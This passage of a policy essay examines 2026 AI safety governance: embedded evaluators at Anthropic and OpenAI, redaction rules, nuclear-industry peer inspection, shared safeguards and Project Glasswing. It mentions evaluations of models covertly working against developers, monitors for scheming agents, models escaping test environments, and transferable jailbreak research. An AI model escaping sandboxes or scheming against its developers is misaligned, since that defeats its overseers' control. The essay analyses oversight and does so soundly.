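Of the ideas in Dario Amodei's September essay, companies acted first on embedded evaluators. Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator that month. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six staff at METR, an outside evaluator, have company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR writes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

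Press accounts disagree about whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Reuters lists them as off limits to METR, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, lists them as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because METR can still take account of evidence that it sees but may not publish.

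Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but may also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

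Until recently METR worked on much tighter terms. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Even in autumn 2026 its terms varied widely between jobs. The table is based on the access notes in METR (2026), a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5; Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*; and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

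| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Opus 5.5, published 22 September | The model, through an API for ten business days, and some other evidence | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of a risk report, published 20 October | The internal version of the report | Veto it or redact any part, though it did neither |
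| Study of how fast AI is speeding up research, published 5 November | Internal data over 11 weeks and about 15 staff interviews | Redact anything not already public |
| Embedded evaluation, announced 15 October | Internal systems, much as an employee would | Require narrowly defined redactions only |

Faculty's position is less clear. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they assess or depending on it financially. Accenture probably passes that test because it is so large. It would have more trouble meeting the standard in an open letter from evaluators, now signed by more than 200 researchers, which objects to any other significant business between an evaluator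 and the company. The letter's test is better, because an auditor can hope for more work from a client without depending on it.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It does accept free access to companies' models, including for its own research and engineering, and it still depends on companies to invite it back.

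### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
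- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These projects are useful, but they give the assessors far less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* makes what may be the most important criticism, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey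 of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something narrower.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This is reasonable for a pilot, but Altman promised access "like" an employee's, and a company could describe almost any outside project as a first step towards that.

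Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring tool had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for a gap in the logs and publish it if it found one. If the logs were outside the agreed scope, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

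### Who controls the report

Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic had softened its position in some of the talks by 8 October. A week later Anthropic announced the METR terms.

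Both companies disputed parts of the Reuters account. Anthropic said that the account did not cover all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported, because a broad right to redact can restrict a report nearly as much as a right to edit.

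The companies have reason to worry that an evaluator working with several developers could carry one company's methods to another, even by accident. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. One measure under discussion would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but exclude the people best placed to compare the two companies. Separate teams within one organisation, together with ordinary security, seem a better compromise. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR already limits its researchers to transcripts from models they are authorised to see and restricts which software can run on its computers.

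Formal rights do not free outside evaluators from pressure to be agreeable. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stood by its findings. They also said that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators after an incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted it. They deserve credit for admitting this. A redaction rule cannot remove that worry, but evaluators would have less reason for it if companies could not dismiss them or were legally required to admit them.

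### What the access has produced

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, was the clearest test of these terms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. But the study had unusually deep access and is a good indication of what such access can produce.

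METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One index of benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR thought that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders could not have established this from released models alone, because some of the evidence came from unreleased ones.

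METR also disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company has an incentive to get such judgments wrong in its own favour, and here an outsider corrected one in public.

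Readers have to take much of that correction on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and refused a small number of requests for data. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. He defended them by saying the material was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

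He may well be right about the roadmap. If the removed pages explain how to double the speed of AI research, publishing them would make the risk worse. But a company could use the same argument to hide anything valuable, and Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public that month. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the text was removed for safety and how much to protect the company.

### Redaction rules that could work

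A redaction rule should let a company protect its secrets but not its reputation. The existing agreements already contain several of the necessary parts, which could form one set of rules:

1. Before the work starts, the two sides agree on a short list of what the company may remove. Embarrassment is not on the list. OpenAI has accepted this with Apollo: it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.
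2. The company may remove evidence but not conclusions.
3. The evaluator marks each redaction, describes in general terms what is missing, and says whether a conclusion depends on it. METR did this in November.
4. The company has a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request redactions. After that the evaluator may publish.
5. A third party with no stake in the company, such as a government institute bound to secrecy, reads the full version and states publicly whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

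The November report needed the fifth rule most. METR could tell readers that its conclusions rested on hidden evidence, but no one else could assess that evidence for them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi preferred a blunter solution, having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read everything. A standing reader would be quicker and probably less likely to leak. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do the job in the United States, though companies might reasonably ask what else the government would do with the information.

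### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators have handled this problem very differently for more than forty years. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other operators feared that another accident could shut down all their reactors, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament.

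About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other operators spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch people work, compare what they see with written performance objectives, and rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO gives the report to the plant's chief executive and does not publish it. But the industry's chief executives meet privately once a year and learn how one another's plants have done. Rees thought the embarrassment of doing badly in front of peers was one of the institute's strongest tools.

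INPO has had help from two outside organizations. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers its ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down, has access to INPO's reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold such reports from the public because the industry had supplied them voluntarily.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator's power mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner changed little. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then blamed the company's senior management. This peer pressure was persuasive now that the plant was losing money every day, and the top executives had left within about a year.

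The industry's record improved. In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically because of a fault about seven times a year. By around 2010, most had no such shutdowns in a typical year. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every operator belonged to it and the regulator had also tightened its own rules after the accident. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO's visits nor the commission's inspectors had caught in time.

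AI companies have some of the conditions that made this work. The companies are few, they have staff who understand one another's systems, and a serious accident at one could bring restrictions on all. Other conditions are missing. No body includes every frontier developer, as INPO includes every American nuclear operator. The federal government does not license AI models, although its order suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that it can stop one. No insurer has comparable power over the companies. AI companies also still disagree about what good practice is, whereas INPO's inspectors can compare a plant with agreed objectives.

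Competition looks like the biggest difference. In 1979 most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another company could not take their customers. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and almost half of the country's reactors passed to companies that sold power competitively. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety at these reactors did not get worse, and on some measures improved. So competition does not have to ruin peer inspection. But electricity is the same whoever produces it, whereas a visitor who learns how a rival trains its AI models has learned much of what makes them worth buying.

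AI companies could avoid part of this difficulty by choosing what visitors inspect. Knowing how a company secures its test environment is worth little to a rival compared with knowing how it trains its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had models break out of test environments. Two engineers from each company could spend a week looking for holes in the other's test environment, using an old model, and learn almost nothing about the other company's next model.

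## Building safeguards together

When a visiting engineer finds a weakness in a company's safeguards, the company still has to fix it, and its rivals may be working on the same fix. Building the fix once and sharing it would save most of them the expense, and in the two-firm example a lower cost was enough to make both firms adopt a safeguard. AI companies already share some safeguards, but the sums involved are small, and the most widely used tools deal with everyday online abuse more than with the severe risks covered by the Seoul commitments.

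### What can be shared

Before sharing a safeguard, a company would want to know whether the safeguard works on other companies' models, whether wider use would help attackers beat it, and whether sharing it would reveal trade secrets.

A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, as a spam filter does. If it reads only the user's question and the model's answer, another company can use it on its own model with some adjustment. A probe does a similar job by reading the numbers inside a model as it works. This can take less computing power, but models arrange those numbers differently, so a probe built for one won't work on another.

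| Safeguard | Does it work on other companies' models? | Does wider use help attackers? | Does it reveal trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of dangerous test questions | Yes | Yes, if the questions leak | Hardly |
| Classifier that reads questions and answers | Mostly, after adjustment | Yes, anyone with a copy can practise on it | A little |
| Signed label showing that a file came from an AI | Yes | Not much, since forgers still need a secret key | No |
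| List of known illegal files | Yes | Somewhat, if the matching method is public | No |
| Training a model to refuse | The method does, the result doesn't | Somewhat | Yes |
| Probe inside a model | No | Somewhat | Yes |
| Isolation of test computers | Only as advice | Yes, if it describes a real network | Sometimes |

The safeguards in the last three rows need work inside each company. One of them, the isolation of test environments, failed at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, and no shared filter would have fixed that.

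### Tests that every company can run

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the fund is worth $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The second group was chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, and Faculty is automating attacks on biological safeguards. The Forum now runs the fund and will spend the remaining money on narrow projects.

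The fund's most useful product so far is probably the Virology Capabilities Test, built by SecureBio. Its 322 questions test practical troubleshooting of laboratory work on viruses. They include original photographs and microscope images, so a model can't simply look up the answers. SecureBio and its co-authors reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the test.

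Several companies have since reported scores on the test or a version of it, which is about as close as the industry has come to a common biological test. The scores are not always comparable, because OpenAI has used a set of 350 questions from SecureBio instead of the 322. SecureBio does not publish the full set, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get it. The fund paid for a second set, with about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the Forum's annual report came out in December 2025, that set was still awaiting a review of whether releasing it would be dangerous.

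A model's high score on written questions does not show that a novice could do the laboratory work with its help. Testing this requires a laboratory and many novices, so it makes sense for companies to share the cost. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, funded a trial that gave some novices an AI model and others only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) appears to report the same trial. Among its 153 participants, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Every company can use this result, although models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

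The guidance and test sets on dual-use questions that members of the Frontier Model Forum developed together are harder to judge. In February 2026 the Forum said it hoped to tell the public more that year, but that some of its tools would be too sensitive to release. By September its list of publications had no title devoted to the guidance or test sets. Some secrecy makes sense, but the Forum could still say how many members use the test sets and whether those members' models make fewer mistakes as a result.

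### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented attempt to share a classifier concerns nuclear weapons. A private company can't easily test for this danger alone, because the people who know which questions are worrying are mostly not allowed to say. From April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's models in a secure environment. After a year, Anthropic and the agency began to build a defence together:

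1. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about making weapons from one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list so that it could legally give it to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial conversations, some harmful and some innocent, and ran the classifier on them. This way it didn't have to show the government its customers' data.
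4. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and tried again.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the innocent ones. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) that it missed the other 5.2%.

These are good results, but they are weaker evidence about real use than they appear. Overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost no prompts from real users are. If the test had 300 prompts, about 80 of them innocent, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations would still have a fair chance of flagging none of the 80. In a million real conversations about nuclear subjects, ten of them dangerous, the same classifier would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 innocent ones.

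When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, Anthropic's classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic cleared them with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. A company that adopted only the classifier would have a worse safeguard than Anthropic's.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon security theatre, because a model that wasn't trained on nuclear secrets can't reveal them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) partly supports her. After workshops with nuclear experts, the Forum concluded that a would-be attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, not knowledge. But it also worried that models could piece together public information about a facility's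 layout and guards. A classifier can also identify a person who is trying to build a weapon, even if the model's answers wouldn't help them. So a nuclear classifier seems worth having, though it is probably less valuable than a biological one.

Anthropic offered the Frontier Model Forum its approach in August 2025 as a blueprint for other developers. There is no public sign that any of them has used it. The Forum's nuclear paper, published five months later, mentions classifiers only as one option. A company could have adopted the approach without announcing it, since the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says it releases nuclear-related information only after expert review.

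Anthropic's offer also depends on the government, because each developer is meant to work with the NNSA. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, then began reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). It is unclear what happened to the joint classifier work. A safeguard with one government partner can lose that partner for reasons unrelated to safety, so it would help if several companies and at least one other body held working copies.

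### Free tools for smaller companies

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that gives its safeguards to anyone who wants them. Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox launched it in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding, more than twice the size of the AI Safety Fund.

Several of ROOST's tools began inside companies. François (2025) reports in *ROOST in Review* that Discord donated Osprey and that ROOST bought Coop from a company called Cove. Osprey looks for patterns of abuse, such as networks of fake accounts, and handles more than 50 million events a day at organisations like the social network Bluesky. Coop passes suspicious material to human reviewers. It can also compare files with lists of known child-abuse images and send reports directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. In ROOST's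 *Coop 1.0*, one unnamed adopter with tens of millions of users estimates that switching to Coop cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95%.

This fits the cost argument, but cheap tools can still be used badly. According to The Washington Times (2026), NCMEC complained that Discord had flagged pictures of adults and of animal abuse as child exploitation, and had often left out the account details investigators need. NCMEC said Discord had improved in 2026. ROOST's own figures measure volume and cost, and it did not announce an independent study of how accurately detection tools find child-abuse material until November 2026.

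The ROOST tool closest to frontier safety is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier that OpenAI released with ROOST in 2025. Most classifiers learn one set of rules in training, but this one reads a company's own rules, written in ordinary language, along with each item and explains its decision. Companies with different rules can therefore use the same classifier. OpenAI said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of examples could still do better on a complicated risk, and that gpt-oss-safeguard was slow and expensive to run on everything. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a child-safety event where OpenAI helped engineers from other companies test and apply the model.

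Because gpt-oss-safeguard has open weights, an attacker can privately test ways to evade it indefinitely. This matters more for biological weapons than for spam, where letting one message in a hundred through does little harm. It seems sensible to publish classifiers for common abuses and share those for rare, catastrophic ones privately.

### Labels of origin

One practice on the Seoul list, labelling AI-made pictures and recordings, already has a common standard called Content Credentials. A coalition founded in 2021 by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others maintains it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon later joined the coalition's steering committee.

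The program that makes a picture attaches a record of how it made the picture and a fingerprint of the picture, then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches. Publishing the standard doesn't help forgers much, because they would still need a secret key. In September 2025 Nikon found that one of its cameras could sign pictures it had not taken, and cancelled that camera's certificates without affecting those of other makers.

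The label is much easier to remove than to forge. Taking a screenshot removes it, and many websites remove it too. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video, which the AI developer had labelled, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice where few would look. The standard is cheap and technically sound, but it helps only if the platforms also use it, and they gain little by doing so.

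### Matching known files

For well over a decade, internet companies have exchanged fingerprints, called hashes, of images and videos that show child abuse. When one company finds a file, the others can use its hash to recognise it without holding a copy.

An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single dot in a picture. Companies therefore use perceptual hashes, which change only a little when the picture does. Meta's free version, PDQ, works like this:

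1. It shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 grey dots.
2. It measures the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 ways.
3. It writes a 1 for each measurement above the median and a 0 for each one below, which gives a string of 256 digits.
4. It compares the string with each one on the list and counts the digits that differ. By Meta's recommended setting, 31 or fewer is a match.

A re-saved copy of a picture might differ from the original in ten digits, while two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 128. A higher limit on differing digits would catch more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

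The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. For terrorist material, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube created a shared database in 2016, which the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) now runs. It held 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Such lists are particularly useful after an attack. After a gunman broadcast his murders at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day, 1.2 million of them as people tried to upload them. People kept editing the video to evade detection, so Facebook gave the other companies hashes of more than 800 versions.

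Some matching methods have proved unreliable. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photographs being uploaded from iPhones to its online storage for known child-abuse images. Within about two weeks, researchers extracted the matching program from Apple's software and made an innocent picture with the same hash as a different picture. Someone could have used such pictures to get innocent people flagged. Apple had planned a second, secret check on its own computers to guard against this. Critics also feared that governments would demand additions to the list of images, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

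Companies can agree more easily on what a shared list should cover for child abuse, which is illegal almost everywhere, than for terrorism. GIFCT's database at first drew mainly on groups that the United Nations had listed, so it covered Islamist groups much better than the far right. GIFCT widened its criteria from 2021. Its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says that GIFCT later asked a research consortium for recommendations on accuracy and transparency, which it planned to carry out during 2025. Each member decides what to do about a match, but an error on the list reaches every member at once. Privacy law can also limit detection. A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules had let messaging services look for child-abuse material voluntarily, and NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* recorded that voluntary detection ended on 3 April 2026.

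Hash lists would not work nearly as well for most dangers from AI. The harm in an abuse image lies in the image itself, and copies of it can be recognised, but a request for help with a weapon can take any number of forms. Companies can exchange lists of known jailbreaks, but an attacker can reword a jailbreak more easily than he can disguise a photograph. To catch new versions, companies need classifiers, which can wrongly flag innocent material that is on no list. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account after a classifier flagged photographs of his sick son that he had taken for a doctor. Google refused to restore the account even after the police had cleared him.

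### The oil companies' shared well cap

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico, and the well beneath it leaked for 87 days. BP had to design and build much of the equipment for stopping the leak while the oil was flowing. That July, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to the Marine Well Containment Company, which would keep such equipment ready. Their commitment was more than eighty times the size of the AI Safety Fund. BP joined later, and the company eventually had ten members.

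The members share the cost of the caps, pipes and ships, and other companies can pay a fee for each well they want covered. By early 2011 the first version could collect up to 60,000 barrels a day, roughly what the BP well had leaked at its worst. In the summer of 2012 the regulator ordered a drill in which Shell and the containment company lowered a cap through nearly 7,000 feet of water and put it under pressure. Apparently, no company has ever needed the equipment to stop a real leak.

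The four companies had announced their plan while the government was still blocking most deepwater drilling, so they had an urgent reason to reassure it. In November 2010, the regulator told operators that they had to show access to containment equipment to get a deepwater permit. This largely ended free-riding, because companies could no longer drill without contributing to the cost of that equipment. The regulator did not specify whose equipment they had to use. Noble Energy, the first company to get a permit after the ban, relied on a rival group organised by the contractor Helix, and the Gulf ended up with two shared systems.

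A well cap is easier to share than most AI safeguards. With suitable connectors it fits many companies' wells, sharing it doesn't reveal where a company has found oil, and nobody is trying to defeat it. But regulators could adapt the permit rule for AI by requiring any company that releases a model with dangerous biological abilities to show that it has a tested classifier, whether built, bought or shared. For now, no equivalent rule requires American companies to pay into the AI Safety Fund.

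### One filter, one failure

A safeguard that many companies share can fail for all of them at once. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Similarly, if every AI company used the same filter, one jailbreak might work on all their models.

How bad this would be depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, their filters fail independently, and at any given moment there is a 10% chance that attackers know a way through a particular filter.

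| Arrangement | Chance that at least one model is open | Chance that all five are open |
|---|---|---|
| Each company has its own filter | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five share one filter | 10% | 10% |
| All five share one filter and each adds its own | 4.1% | 0.0001% |

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model to fail, so for this danger the chance that at least one fails matters most, and the shared filter is much safer than five separate ones. A failure of all five models at once matters more for crimes that depend on volume, such as automated fraud, or for customers who need one model to stay safe while another is repaired. People who object that a shared filter could fail everywhere at once tend to be thinking of this second kind of danger.

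The common filter's 10% chance of failure is only an assumption. Five companies could afford to build a better filter than any of them has alone, and a member that found a flaw could warn the others through the Forum. But attackers would try harder to break a filter that all five companies use. If that raises its chance of failure above 41%, the common filter loses its advantage against the weapon-maker.

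Separate filters are not fully independent either. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on small open-weight models and tested them on commercial models whose internals they could not see. The jailbreaks worked on about two-thirds of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Companies had ended up with a shared weakness without coordinating, though one that had done something different largely avoided it. The models are long out of date, but the result is still a good reason for companies to vary their safeguards.

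The objection is usually answered by adding layers. Nuclear facilities call this "defence in depth", which the Frontier Model Forum describes as using several independent barriers so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. An AI company could put the shared filter in front of its own refusal training, probes and account checks, while companies that make DNA to order screen their customers separately. In the example, one extra filter at each company cuts the chance of an opening from 10% to 4.1%. The gain would be smaller if the same people had built both layers from the same examples. SecureBio wrote the virology test, won another grant from the AI Safety Fund and reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, so anything its experts overlook could be missing from several layers.

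Companies can also install updates to a common filter at different times, so that a faulty update does not reach all of them at once. Keeping the extra layers will be harder, because a company with a free common filter has less reason to pay for its own. If all five dropped their extra layers, each would save money, but the chance of an opening would go back up to 10%.

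## Partnerships with the industries exposed to the risk

A filter restricts only the model it is attached to, so a criminal who can't get past one company's filter can try a stolen model, or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Other protections work whichever model the attacker uses. If a software maker fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, no AI can break in through that flaw. If a DNA supplier refuses to make a dangerous sequence, an attacker who has the design still lacks the material.

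AI companies can't do these things themselves, because they write little of the world's software and don't make DNA. But they can tell software developers and DNA manufacturers what their models have found, or let them use the models before attackers have anything as good.

These partnerships help only with dangers that depend on a third party, such as a supplier or the maker of flawed software, so they don't help when a fraudster uses a model to write persuasive lies.

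### Partner or customer?

AI companies call many arrangements partnerships, including some that are close to ordinary sales. They differ in who gets access, on what conditions, and what the partners owe in return beyond money.

The two largest programmes are for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offers selected organisations a model that the company considered too dangerous to release. Security firms can join OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, on terms set out in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). OpenAI also sells Daybreak to American government bodies at a discount.

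| Arrangement | Who gets access | Conditions | Published duty to report back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale | Almost anyone who pays | Terms of use | None |
| Glasswing, at launch | Organisations chosen by Anthropic | Defensive work | Partners share information with one another "to the extent they're able" |
| Daybreak, for security firms | Approved firms, which may not pass the model on to their customers | Identity checks, agreed limits on testing, logging and human oversight, depending on the work | None stated |
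| Daybreak Blue, for government | Every verified government body, at half price | Verification | None stated |

Glasswing comes closest to a full partnership, but its duty to report is weak, because a partner can share nothing if its lawyers object and still comply. A stronger duty might require each partner to tell the others about any flaw in a component they all use within 30 days of fixing it, and to publish each quarter how many flaws it has found and fixed.

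A sale can reduce risk as much as a partnership. A city that buys Daybreak at half price and repairs its systems is as safe as one that got the model free. The distinction between sales and partnerships still matters when a company cites its customer list as evidence that it has kept a safety promise.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It said its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Eleven organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access.

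Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all develop AI models of their own, so Anthropic was giving an unreleased model to rivals. The testing agreement it discussed with OpenAI in the same year would not have included access to unreleased models. Developers can apparently trust rivals with more access when the rivals are using a model to examine their own software than when they are testing the model itself.

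Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The $100 million figure is based on those prices, and the credits presumably cost Anthropic a good deal less. Prices for a later version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, start at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

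On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check this figure, because publishing the details before the repairs would help attackers. Anthropic gave much more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use:

| Flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
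|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They and Anthropic confirmed that about nine in ten of the flaws they checked were real, but more than a third were either less serious than the model had rated them or not flaws at all. If the partners' count of 10,000 relies on similar ratings, which Anthropic doesn't make clear, the number of serious flaws might be nearer 6,000, which is still very large for a few weeks' work.

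Some of the 530 reports went out unchecked because the maintainers receiving them preferred to get them straight away. Anthropic also cautioned that it was early in the usual 90 days before publication, and that it had probably missed some repairs made without an announcement. The 14% repaired by May is therefore a poor guide to the share that maintainers will eventually repair.

Some individual findings are easier to verify because the software's makers have fixed the flaws. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. These examples are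 good evidence that the model finds real flaws, but not of how well it performs on average, because Anthropic picked them. None of the figures measures whether attackers have broken into fewer systems.

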